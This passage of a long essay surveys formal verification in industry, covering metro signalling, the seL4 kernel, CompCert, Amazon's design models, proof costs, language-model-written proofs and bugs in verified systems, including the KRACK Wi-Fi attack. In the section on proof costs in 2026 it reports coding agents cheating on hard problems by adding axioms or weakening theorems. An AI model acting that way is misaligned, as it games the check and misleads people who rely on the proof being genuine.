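One of these functions deals with broken *track circuits*, the sensors that detect a train on a stretch of track. A broken circuit reports its stretch as occupied, which is safe but holds up traffic. Octys also calculates where trains are, and the interlocking treats a stretch as free if either source reports it free. This makes the interlocking slower to notice an arriving train. If the delay is too long, the train could seem to vanish between two stretches, and the interlocking could unlock a switch in front of it.

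Suppose a train is moving from stretch N₀ to the next stretch, N₁. The interlocking must register N₁ as occupied before it registers N₀ as free. It does the first at most Tmax after the front of the train enters N₁, and the second at least Tmin after the rear leaves N₀. Between these two moments the train travels its own length, so the order is right if

Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed

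For example, a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second travels its own length in 3.75 seconds, so the two delays may differ by at most 3.75 seconds. The older system took only about 0.2 seconds to register a train, so the condition had never mattered in practice. Comptier and colleagues did not find this condition in the Octys documents, although the actual values satisfied it. One sentence in their paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but the formula below it is correct.

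They also removed assumptions one at a time to confirm that the proof failed without each one, much like the minimality test for subgoals. No prover could detect whether some other document described a function that bypassed the proved mechanisms, so they read all the source documents, section by section. Octys was already running on several Paris lines by then, and the analysis was still unfinished in 2017. A proof done after deployment can uncover a missing condition, but the design is harder to change by then.

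ClearSy has since applied the approach to the European control system for main lines, where the scenarios are more complex than in a metro. According to its *Formal Validation and ERTMS Simulation* (2024), the team models the safety reasoning instead of the whole system and produces a report of about 200 pages with an equivalent formal proof.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4 is a small kernel with about 10,000 lines of verified code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe a chain with five main levels:

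| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Security properties | Programs cannot change or read data without permission, or block one another's resources |
| Abstract specification | What each call to the kernel does |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms, translated from a prototype |
| C code | The kernel as programmers wrote it |
| Binary code | The kernel as the processor runs it |

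Refinement proofs show that the executable specification implements the abstract one, and that the C code implements the executable one. The team proved the security properties for the specification, and refinement ensures that they also hold for the C code, although confidentiality needs additional assumptions about the hardware. The team compiles the C code with GCC, a large, ordinary compiler. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's developers, notes that such a compiler probably has bugs and may interpret C differently than the proofs assume. Automatic tools therefore check the binary code that GCC produces for seL4.

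According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code for Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of kernel startup code, the management of memory caches, and the hardware itself all work correctly. Drivers for devices that write directly to memory need separate verification to ensure that the devices don't overwrite the kernel. For virtual memory, the machine-checked proof cannot confirm that the team has identified every necessary condition, so readers have to trust the team on that.

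The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can pass. This is known to be false, because a program can also learn secrets from how long operations take. The theorem still holds for the channels in the model, but engineers need other protection against timing attacks.

The guarantees also depend on the version of seL4 and how people use it. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that different processors have different sets of proofs. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, for instance, was completed only in 2026. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that building a system on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. If the system's designer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will correctly allow those writes.

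According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the correctness proof in 2009, although small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code. This comparison is better than the one for the metros because both kinds of code belong to the same kernel. But it is not controlled, since the unverified code includes hardware interfaces and support for several processors, which are also harder to get right.

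### The CompCert compiler

The seL4 tools check what a compiler produced for one program. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria, comes with a proof that covers every program it compiles. Leroy's *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009) states the theorem that if the compiler produces assembly code without reporting an error, and the source program never does anything that C leaves undefined, then the assembly code's observable behaviour is one that the source program allows. The 2009 version worked in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof, which together cover the whole translation.

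Observable behaviour includes whether a program finishes, so the compiler cannot turn a program that stops into one that runs forever. Compilation therefore preserves some liveness properties, which ordinary Event-B refinement does not. The proof did not cover the parser that reads the source text, or the assembler and linker that produce the executable from the assembly code. It also assumed that the program never runs out of memory for its function calls.

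The seL4 Foundation cites random tests of C compilers in which CompCert's 2011 development version was the only compiler that testers could not find compiling a program wrongly, after about six years of processor time. But CompCert's correctness theorem takes the source program as its specification. If a programmer's refund software pays every customer twice, the assembly code CompCert produces will do the same.

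### Amazon's design models

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), by Chris Newcombe and colleagues, describes how the company's engineers check designs with less proof and more search. Before or alongside the code, engineers model a design in TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language, and state properties it must satisfy, such as never losing data. A model checker then searches all the states of a small instance. For the database service DynamoDB, it found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data, which reviews and tests had missed. The shortest version had 35 steps.

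This approach usually has only one formal level. Newcombe and colleagues say they do not know whether the code implements the checked design correctly. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), by Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai, describes one way to reduce this uncertainty. Engineers model a service in P, a language of communicating state machines, and a tool called PObserve compares logs from the running service with that model. This can reveal that the code has departed from the design, but only in recorded runs.

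Amazon used P when its storage service S3 moved to *strong consistency*, which means that anyone who reads a file gets the latest version. This property is unusually close to what customers want because the outcome is data inside Amazon's own system, unlike a refund, which has to pass through an outside bank.

### What the top-level statements leave open

Most of these statements are safety properties, or say that a component does what its specification or source program prescribes. Each can be true while the people who rely on the system are badly served:

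| Project | Statement proved or checked | A failure it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Line 14 | The safety software meets its specification | The track data are wrong |
| Flushing line | Trains do not collide, derail on a switch that is not locked in position, or speed | A fire breaks out on a train |
| seL4 | The kernel follows its specification and isolates programs | A program with permission to read a secret sends it to the wrong person |
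| CompCert | Compiled code does only what the source allows | The source program is wrong |
| Amazon | A small instance of the design has the stated properties | The code departs from the design |

Sabatier and Burdy acknowledge that the properties in their own work, the absence of collisions and speeding, are a means to a higher goal, that nobody gets hurt. They ask whether a proof of that goal would be too global. Such a proof would need further assumptions about fire, smoke, electrocution and assault.

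They also explain why proofs about whole railways usually leave out functional goals. At that level, the functional goal is performance, such as running trains as close together as is safe. The Octys models, for example, require a train to stop before its limit but do not predict how it will accelerate, so a metro in which no train ever left the platform would satisfy the safety theorems. Railways can accept this because a stationary train is usually safe and passengers soon notice that it isn't moving.

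### Which projects people write up

We cannot tell from these projects how often such efforts succeed, because teams that abandon a proof rarely publish a paper about it and suppliers have little reason to advertise the customers they lost. Ter Beek and colleagues describe a 2009 survey of 62 industrial projects in which participants directly supplied the information for all but six. They also cite a report that lists 30 success stories, one for each year from 1982 to 2011. Their own history is deliberately selective and focuses on influential work.

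The overviews are not independent either. Thierry Lecomte of ClearSy is an author of this history, of ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues' *Formal Methods in Industry*, and of *The First Twenty-Five Years of Industrial Use of the B-Method* (2020). Leuschel (2021) draws on the last of these in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*. The people who built the systems know them best, so their accounts are good evidence of what was proved and assumed, though weaker evidence that the method would work for another team.

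Ter Beek and colleagues give a few signs of the missing cases. They report that industrial use of the classical B method outside railways has declined, and they list the need for expertise and the cost of exhaustive proof among the obstacles. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list projects when the projects begin and follow all of them, including those that are abandoned.

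## What specification and proof cost

Teams that finish a proof often publish how much work it took, but their totals cover different things. Writing a specification and checking that it matches what people want takes more work as the number of different goals grows. Proving that the code or plan meets the specification takes more work as each specification gets larger. Teams also have to redo part of both whenever something changes, and this work grows with how often rules and tools change. An airline considering verified refund plans needs separate estimates for all three.

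### What the seL4 figures count

The best-known figure in the field is that verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. Klein et al. (2014) break it down as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Proof tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 0.2 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
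| Total | 20.5 |

Designing and writing the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. *Proof Statistics*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives a total of about 25 person-years, including documentation. Heiser (2025) argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that comparisons between seL4 and other projects should use 11 person-years, because later projects can reuse the tools and libraries.

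How much effort verification adds depends on whether the comparison uses the actual project's figure or a forecast for a later one. A standard estimate from the number of lines of code puts ordinary development of such a kernel at 4 person-years. The actual project took 22.7, more than five times as much. Klein et al. forecast that a team repeating the exercise for a new kernel would need 8, or twice the standard estimate.

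Writing the two specifications took less than 3% of the verification effort, but this figure understates the work of getting them right. A tool translated the executable specification from a prototype that had taken two person-years to design and write. The first refinement proof then led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of these changes corrected faults in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. So part of the eight person-years recorded as proof went into finding and correcting faults in the specifications.

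Refinement made some later proofs much less work, because the team could do them on the abstract specification. Integrity, meaning that programs cannot change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the team's estimate for proving it directly on the code. Confidentiality, which refinement alone does not preserve, took 40.7 person-months, partly because the team had to make the abstract specification deterministic and update the existing proofs.

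### Seven months of manual proof for a metro line

Figures for the B method look very different. Jean-Raymond Abrial published them for two driverless lines in *Formal Methods in Industry: Achievements, Problems, Future* (2006):

| | Paris line 14 | Roissy airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada generated | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
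| Share that needed a person | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Person-months spent on those | 7.1 | 4.6 |

On line 14, the prover discharged almost 92% of the obligations automatically, and people proved the other 2,250 or so at about 300 a month. The seven months don't include writing the B models, which must have taken far longer, because finishing them in that time would have meant writing 16,000 lines of formal specification and refinement a month, and nobody works that fast. In these projects, proof already took less work than writing the models in the 1990s. The engineers achieved this by adding detail in small steps, which produces many easy obligations instead of a few hard ones.

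### Why doubling a specification can quadruple the proof

People often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless, because one program can have specifications of very different strength. For a sorting program, a weak specification might require only that the output is in order and as long as the input. A program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy it. A full specification also requires each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Proving the full specification takes more work, although the code is the same.

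Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, compared proofs with statements instead. Their data came from seL4 and the two largest software verifications in a public archive of proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle. It comprised 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate theorems of a large proof, and about 215,000 lines of proof. They measured a statement by the number of different definitions in it, and a proof by all the lines needed to establish the statement. Within each project, proof size P grew roughly with the square of statement size S:

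P ≈ c · S²

If c is 0.02, a statement with 300 definitions needs 0.02 × 300² = 1,800 lines of proof, and one with 600 definitions needs 0.02 × 600² = 7,200, four times as many. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found across nine seL4-related projects that effort rises in proportion to lines of proof, so the working time would also roughly quadruple.

An example from Event-B makes the quadratic growth more intuitive. Every event has to preserve every invariant, so a machine with 10 events and 10 invariants has 100 combinations to check, and one with 20 of each has 400.

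The rule is too imprecise to estimate a project's cost. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that c varies widely between projects. In most of them, the correlation is much weaker unless one leaves out definitions that the proof never uses, and an engineer can only guess beforehand which those will be. A later study of about 200 articles in the same archive found a good fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among those 50. Some short statements are also extremely hard to prove, and Klein and colleagues give Fermat's Last Theorem as an example.

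If the square rule holds, splitting a specification saves work. Each half needs a quarter of the original proof effort, so the two together need half. Heiser generalises this to k equal parts, which together need 1/k of the original effort, but warns that their combined specification is usually longer than the original and that somebody must also prove that the parts fit together. seL4 gains little from splitting because almost everything in the kernel depends on everything else. An agent's plan is easier to divide. "Find the booking" and "pay the refund" share little beyond a booking number and the refund amount, so each can have its own short contract.

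### The cost of change

Klein et al. also recorded what it took to update the proofs when the kernel changed:

| Change | Making the change | Updating the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About 1 day | 2 to 3 days |
| A system call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than 0.25 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
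| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Not given; under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row shows that the size of a change is a poor predictor of the proof effort it requires. The kernel already had permissions, but it created and deleted them under tightly controlled conditions. It created and deleted the new ones during ordinary messages, which broke invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Paying in instalments would be a similar change to the refund model. It would take a few lines of code, but it would break the invariant that the customer has received either 0 or 120 euros.

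Developers of a verified system no longer have to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which saves them a common kind of work. Gerwin Klein (2015), who helped write the proof, told users on a mailing list that keeping it up to date was significant work, but not so much that the team doubted it could continue. The team first tried new features without proof and verified only the ones worth keeping.

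### What practitioners report

Effort logs exist for only a few projects. Surveys reach more people, but they collect judgements instead of recorded hours.

*Formal Methods: Practice and Experience* (2009), by Jim Woodcock and colleagues, surveyed 62 industrial projects, mostly using data from the participants. Formal methods reportedly saved time in about three times as many projects as they added time, and lowered costs in about five times as many as they raised them. More than half of the projects, though, had no effect or no data. The participants also had to estimate what their project would have cost without formal methods, and people who had abandoned the methods had less reason to take part.

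Mario Gleirscher and Diego Marmsoler surveyed 216 professionals online for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (2020). Respondents generally found formal methods useful and intended to use them more, but found them hard to use. They saw scalability, skills and education as the main challenges. Anyone who came across the questionnaire could choose to answer it, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in formal methods.

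*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, by Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol, collected answers to 30 questions from 130 selected experts, mainly academics. The experts often blamed slow adoption on engineers' lack of training. Their answers show how specialists see their field, but an engineering manager who had rejected formal methods because of cost might have given a different reason.

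All three surveys took place before language models could write long proofs, so their findings about how hard theorem provers are to use may be out of date, but somebody still has to understand the specification.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, December 2025) argued that language models would change the economics of verification. A nonsensical proof does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Ten months later, an unusually large project supported this view. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checked proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code.

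The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. As OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains, software turned these tests into formal specifications automatically. Claude then had to prove that no input could cause a crash, and along the way it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the result:

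- The proofs cover 239 test programs, not every way of calling the libraries.
- Each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The programs run on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.
- The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

A library can satisfy all this and still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression library that returned an empty file for every input would pass if the test did not check the file's contents.

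The proofs have about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times as many as seL4's proofs had in 2009, although they establish much less about each program. Line count was a fair measure of effort when people wrote the proofs, but a model can now produce 600,000 lines for a single program, so the count mainly indicates how much computing was used.

The project is strong evidence that proof now takes less work, but weak evidence about how much work specification takes, because its designers chose a property that needs hardly any. "The program does not crash" means the same for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet parser, and it can be stated without knowing what the library is for. Claude also proved that one component, the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, agrees with the published standard. L. Peter Deutsch and Jean-loup Gailly had already done much of that specification work when they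 wrote the standard in 1996.

Working on compiled code also lets a team reuse one model of the machine for programs in different languages, since they all compile to instructions for the same processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar effort for x86, the instruction set of most desktop computers and servers. The effort combines language models with guidance from human experts and aims to produce a workflow that others can reuse.

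### What a proof costs in 2026

Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, measured the price of proofs in dollars. Their system, CoCo-Prover, tries simple automation first and pays for a language model's reasoning only where it seems necessary. It had a limit of $30 per problem. The table shows its results with GPT-5.6-Terra, where the average cost covers solved problems only:

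| Benchmark | Problems solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER (single functions) | 161 of 161 | $0.62 |
| VERINA (single functions) | 189 of 189 | $1.30 |
| AlgoVeri (single functions) | 69 of 77 | $1.08 |
| NTP4VC (proof obligations from C and Why3 programs) | 268 of 300 | $0.90 |

With the cheaper model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved all the VERINA problems for an average of 42 cents each. Larger programs remained difficult. CoCo-Prover solved at most 26 of the 43 tasks in Vero, each of which spreads obligations over a whole code repository. Ordinary coding agents solved at most three.

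Reusing proofs also helped here. In a test on 30 problems, Yao and colleagues removed the component that proposes shared lemmas, which the system can prove once and use several times. Without it, the total cost rose by 42% and the system solved three fewer problems.

In all these tests, the benchmark's builders or the experimenters had fixed the theorem beforehand, so the prices exclude specification. Yao and colleagues also saw coding agents cheat on hard problems by adding an axiom or weakening the theorem. Anyone paying a dollar per proof therefore needs a separate check that the agent proved the theorem it was given.

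Individual projects show how much costs still vary:

- In July 2025, before agents were much help, a team at Category spent four person-weeks on a proof about a model of a blockchain. The theorem, described in Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, is that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees.
- The developer of the Fiducia programming language ran Claude for four days at a cost of about $3,000. After more than 3,000 attempts to compile the proof, five lemmas were still unproved.
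- Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the translation of a 129-page proof, and of the mathematics behind it, into a form that a computer can check. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the run at 11 days and six billion tokens of output, which would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model.

Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, confirms the warning that a short statement can need an enormous proof. But refund plans contain little deep mathematics. Their proof obligations look more like those of the metro systems, where a few simple facts about sums and stages have to hold in many cases.

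### Whether specification is now the main cost

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but they cite research by others. In one study, an agent wrote graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean. The checker accepted 89.5% as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, formal models of real distributed systems scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

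These studies show that models often write incorrect specifications, but not how much work it takes to correct them. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether specification is the most laborious part. A 40% error rate is a nuisance if a reviewer can spot a typical error in a minute, but it makes specification the bottleneck if finding one takes a week.

seL4's two formal specifications took only seven person-months, according to the effort log, and the first refinement proof began while the design was still in progress. Tolmach and Klaus also write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before a single proof mattered, but the total reaches years only if it includes the prototype and the corrections that the proof prompted. This matters for the forecast because, if attempting a proof is one of the main ways to find faults in a specification, making proofs less work should also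 make specifications easier to correct.

*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, comes closer to measuring the effort involved. It reports that verifying the mathematics of Succinct's VEIL system took one to two times as long as writing the paper about it. As far as the team could tell, Claude did not cut corners in the proofs. The team did find mistakes in the part that people had to trust, most of them only after building a tool that made the definitions and theorems easier to review. This suggests that people gave more attention to reading statements than to proofs, but the account covers one project and gives no hours for either.

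Drafting specifications is also becoming easier. According to a summary by ScienceToStartup, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, and 81.3% passed the benchmark's stricter scoring. The problems involve only small, well-described functions. But if a model can draft most specifications correctly, the remaining work is finding the ones it got wrong.

That work is hard to automate. Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*) points out that nobody needs to review a checked proof, but people still need to review the definitions and models behind it. Keles also expects correctness to be harder to define the closer software is to its users. Databases have a fairly clear standard of correctness, while the standard for a user interface depends on taste and convention. By that reasoning, "the provider transfers this sum once" is easy to specify,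 but "the customer is satisfied" may be impossible to specify.

Whenever proof takes less work, specification's share of the total rises, even if specification takes no more work than before. If proving seL4 had taken no work, specification would have made up most of the remaining verification work and still taken only months. Nobody has published a log of hours, comparable to the one for seL4, in which specification took more work than proof on a project where AI wrote the proofs. The evidence supports the narrower claim that people still have to review specifications and that models do not yet do this reliably for them.

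Proofs that take little effort can also help with the review. Klein and colleagues (2017) recommend proving short, general properties about a long specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity. An airline could use a prover to check whether its refund rules imply that no customer receives more than they paid. This property is one line long, so a manager can confirm that it is stated correctly, and a failed proof may reveal a fault in forty pages of rules.

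### A metro line and a refund

RATP could afford years of work on the specification of line 14 because the same software then controlled every train for decades. An agent may receive a new goal every minute. What it costs to specify a task depends on how much of the specification the task shares with others. If writing and reviewing a specification costs K, n tasks use it, and checking the details of each task costs r, then

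cost per task = K/n + r

Suppose an airline spends 40 hours specifying its refund rules and pays 1,000 refunds a day. Over a year, that comes to about 0.4 seconds of work per refund. Even 400 hours would come to only 4 seconds. But if every refund needed its own specification, and someone spent five minutes reviewing each, the airline would need 83 hours of review a day. The number of tasks that share a specification therefore matters more than how long it took to write.

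Soteria's rules took only a few hours per domain to write, and then applied to every task in that domain. An airline can likewise specify once that "the customer of booking b has received the sum s" and fill in b and s for each case. A proof that covers all bookings and sums can also be reused as long as the plan stays the same. If the model writes a new plan for every customer, the airline has to pay for a new proof each time. At about a dollar per proof, that is acceptable for a refund of 120 euros but not for telling a customer their gate number.

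Some of r always remains, because the agent or a person still has to choose the right template and fill in the right booking. As the earlier example of cancelling the wrong trip shows, a proof does not catch mistakes in those choices. Upkeep is also likely to cost more for an airline than for a metro, because payment providers revise their tools and each revision may change a contract. A model can redo the proofs overnight, but somebody has to notice that the provider now keeps idempotency keys for one day instead of thirty.

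A request such as "prepare for my business trip" has no template, but general rules can still supply part of its specification, for example that the agent must not exceed the budget or share the traveller's passport number. These prohibitions apply to thousands of different tasks, so the cost of writing them is shared. A description of a successful trip applies to one traveller and one week, so its whole cost falls on a single task. Companies therefore have a financial reason to verify that their agents obey the prohibitions without proving that they achieve the goal.

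## Defects found in systems that had been verified

As proofs get cheaper, companies will rely on more of them, so it matters more what a finished proof leaves out. One way to find out is to look for faults in systems that people have already verified. The chain from what somebody wanted to what happened can break at five links:

- *Intent*: the specification leaves out something people wanted.
- *Specification*: a formal statement is wrong, or several statements together do not imply the goal.
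- *Environment*: something outside the proof, such as a network, a disk or unverified code, does not behave as assumed. (The wet runway at Warsaw is an example.)
- *Tool*: the software that checks the proof, or translates the model into code, makes a mistake.
- *Execution*: the proved program does not run as the proof supposes, for instance because it runs out of memory.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

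A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages get lost and machines crash. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code, listed its assumptions, and ran the systems while a test program duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned false errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

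They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and 11 in what they call the *shim layer*, the thin layer of code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. They traced one of these 11 to code generated from a verified source, which ran out of stack memory. Sorted by broken link, the bugs look like this:

| Broken link | Bugs | Example | Would another refinement level have caught it? |
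|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1 | IronFleet's specification lets a server carry out one request twice | No |
| Specification | 1 | A check that a photo exists looks at the accompanying text instead | No |
| Environment | 10 | Verdi erases its old backup before it has saved the new one | Yes, if the model includes crashes at that moment |
| Tool | 3 | A build program reports success when the prover has crashed | No |
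| Execution | 1 | A server crashes while helping another catch up on 500,000 missed requests | Only if the model counts memory |

Adding another refinement level helps with the environment bugs only if that level models the environment correctly. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that can lose or duplicate packets, so a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. An engineer who extended the proof down to individual packets, but still assumed that each arrives exactly once, would have proved the faulty program correct.

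The IronFleet bug resembles the double refund, because the specification does not require the program to discard repeated requests. The program does discard them, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, it still passed verification. They then combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one request to the counter could leave it at any value. More refinement would not help, because every later level may do whatever the top level allows. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission but did not consider it a bug, because they thought the application using their library could discard repeats itself. That division of labour is reasonable, provided the application's programmer knows about it.

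The most alarming bugs were in the verification tools. The build program read Dafny's report of no errors but stopped before the line saying that the prover had crashed. When that happened, any program could pass, including one that asserted something false. Dafny also reported files as verified if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS. Neither bug was in the verifiers' reasoning components, and the developers fixed both. A simple precaution is to occasionally give the verifier a false statement and check that it rejects it.

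### What the search did not find

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for mistakes in the verified systems' protocols, the rules by which servers reach agreement, and found none. Protocols are notoriously hard to program, and in one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Their explanation is that a verified component can fail only if it has a bug and a fault in the specification or verifier hides that bug.

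The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. The four unverified systems are larger, have many more users, and got their bug reports from those users rather than from an eight-month search. Fonseca and colleagues decline to compare total bug counts for these reasons. Jones (2017), in a mailing list message titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, also objects that one should ask which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Nobody knows how many bugs Verdi's developers would have removed by spending the same time on testing.

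There is some evidence that proving the code, not just the design, makes a difference. Verdi implements the Raft protocol, whose core has a published formal specification. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* discusses bugs in ordinary implementations, which programmers wrote without a proof connecting their code to that specification. For mistakes in the protocol itself, these implementations lack the further level of refinement that such a proof would provide. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in the point, though Fonseca and colleagues also recommended more tests. Their test programs, aimed at the shim layer, the specifications and the tools, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

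### Eleven compilers and the same random programs

Compilers allow a properly controlled comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong, so they did not need to specify the correct output. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

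Defects have been found in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. One version treated −1 as a very large unsigned number and so evaluated −1 as greater than 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source program for the proved part. The fault was therefore in the proof's environment, and in this case a further level did help, since CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the front end's conversions. In two other cases, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field, because its formal model of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler caught these errors, as the developers had assumed it would.

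After that, Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's 2011 development version. Every other compiler that Yang and colleagues tested had bugs in its middle stages, which transform and optimise the program, but they found none in CompCert's middle stages, which have been proved correct.

CompCert may have done well partly because it attempts fewer optimisations than its rivals, but Csmith also found two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM with optimisation switched off. A more serious limit is that Csmith does not generate programs with strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the experiment gives no comparison for those. Testing also greatly improved the unverified compilers. LLVM 2.4 miscompiled 7.5% of a million random programs, while LLVM 2.8, released after its developers had fixed dozens of the reported bugs, miscompiled about two in a million. An unverified compiler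 therefore eventually came close to CompCert on the kind of program Csmith generates. I still expect the proof to matter more on programs that no tester has thought to generate.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

When a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 standard, it and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. When the laptop receives the third message, it *installs* the key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it, and then sends the fourth message as confirmation. The sender encrypts each packet of data with the key and a *nonce*, a number that starts at 0 and increases with every packet.

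If the fourth message is lost, the router resends the third, and the laptop installs the same key again, which resets the nonce to 0. An attacker within range can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published the attack in 2017, after Vanhoef had looked at one operating system's key installation code and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

Reusing a nonce is dangerous because the key and the nonce together determine a string of bits, the *keystream* S, which the laptop combines with the message. Writing ⊕ for the operation that flips a bit wherever the other string has a 1, two messages m₁ and m₂ sent with the same nonce become

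c₁ = m₁ ⊕ S and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ S, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The keystream has cancelled out. An attacker who knows or guesses m₁ can work out m₂ without ever learning the key.

Researchers had proved the handshake secure in 2005, and according to Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), that proof seems to be correct. There were also proofs for the encryption. In simplified form, the argument for secret messages had two premises:

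- H: after the handshake, only the laptop and the router know the key.
- E: if only they know the key, and no nonce occurs twice with the same key, then the messages are secret.

H and E do not together imply that the messages are secret. That also requires N, that no nonce occurs twice with the same key, and the attack makes N false while H and E stay true. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that nobody had proved the combination secure. The fault is in the specification, and it is the kind that the KAOS test for a complete set of subgoals is meant to find.

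Another refinement level would not have caught the defect if it only added detail to the handshake. An engineer could have added lost and repeated messages to the model and still proved that the key stays secret, because this attack does not reveal the key. The new level would have correctly refined a goal that was too weak to rule out the attack.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, built the first model detailed enough to show the attack. They identify three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which was enough to hide it:

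- It did not model the properties of the encryption.
- It left out most of the counters, and assumed that the one it included only ever goes up.
- It treated each protocol as a fixed sequence of steps, without the repeats that reset a counter.

Their own model includes the handshake, the encryption and the power-saving sleep mode. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that an attacker who sees a reused nonce learns the key, so that the attack shows up as a violation of H. The model exhibits the attack when it is unpatched. After two of the patches that Vanhoef and Piessens proposed were added, a prover took about two hours to prove that the keys stay secret, with most of that time spent proving that no nonce repeats.

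Cremers and colleagues already knew about the attack, so their success doesn't show that a similar effort in 2005 would have found it. But their proof was still useful, because an earlier round of patches had rested on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around them.

The main patch works much like the refund agent's idempotency key: if the laptop has already installed this key, it leaves the nonce alone.

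### A dispute about verified cryptography

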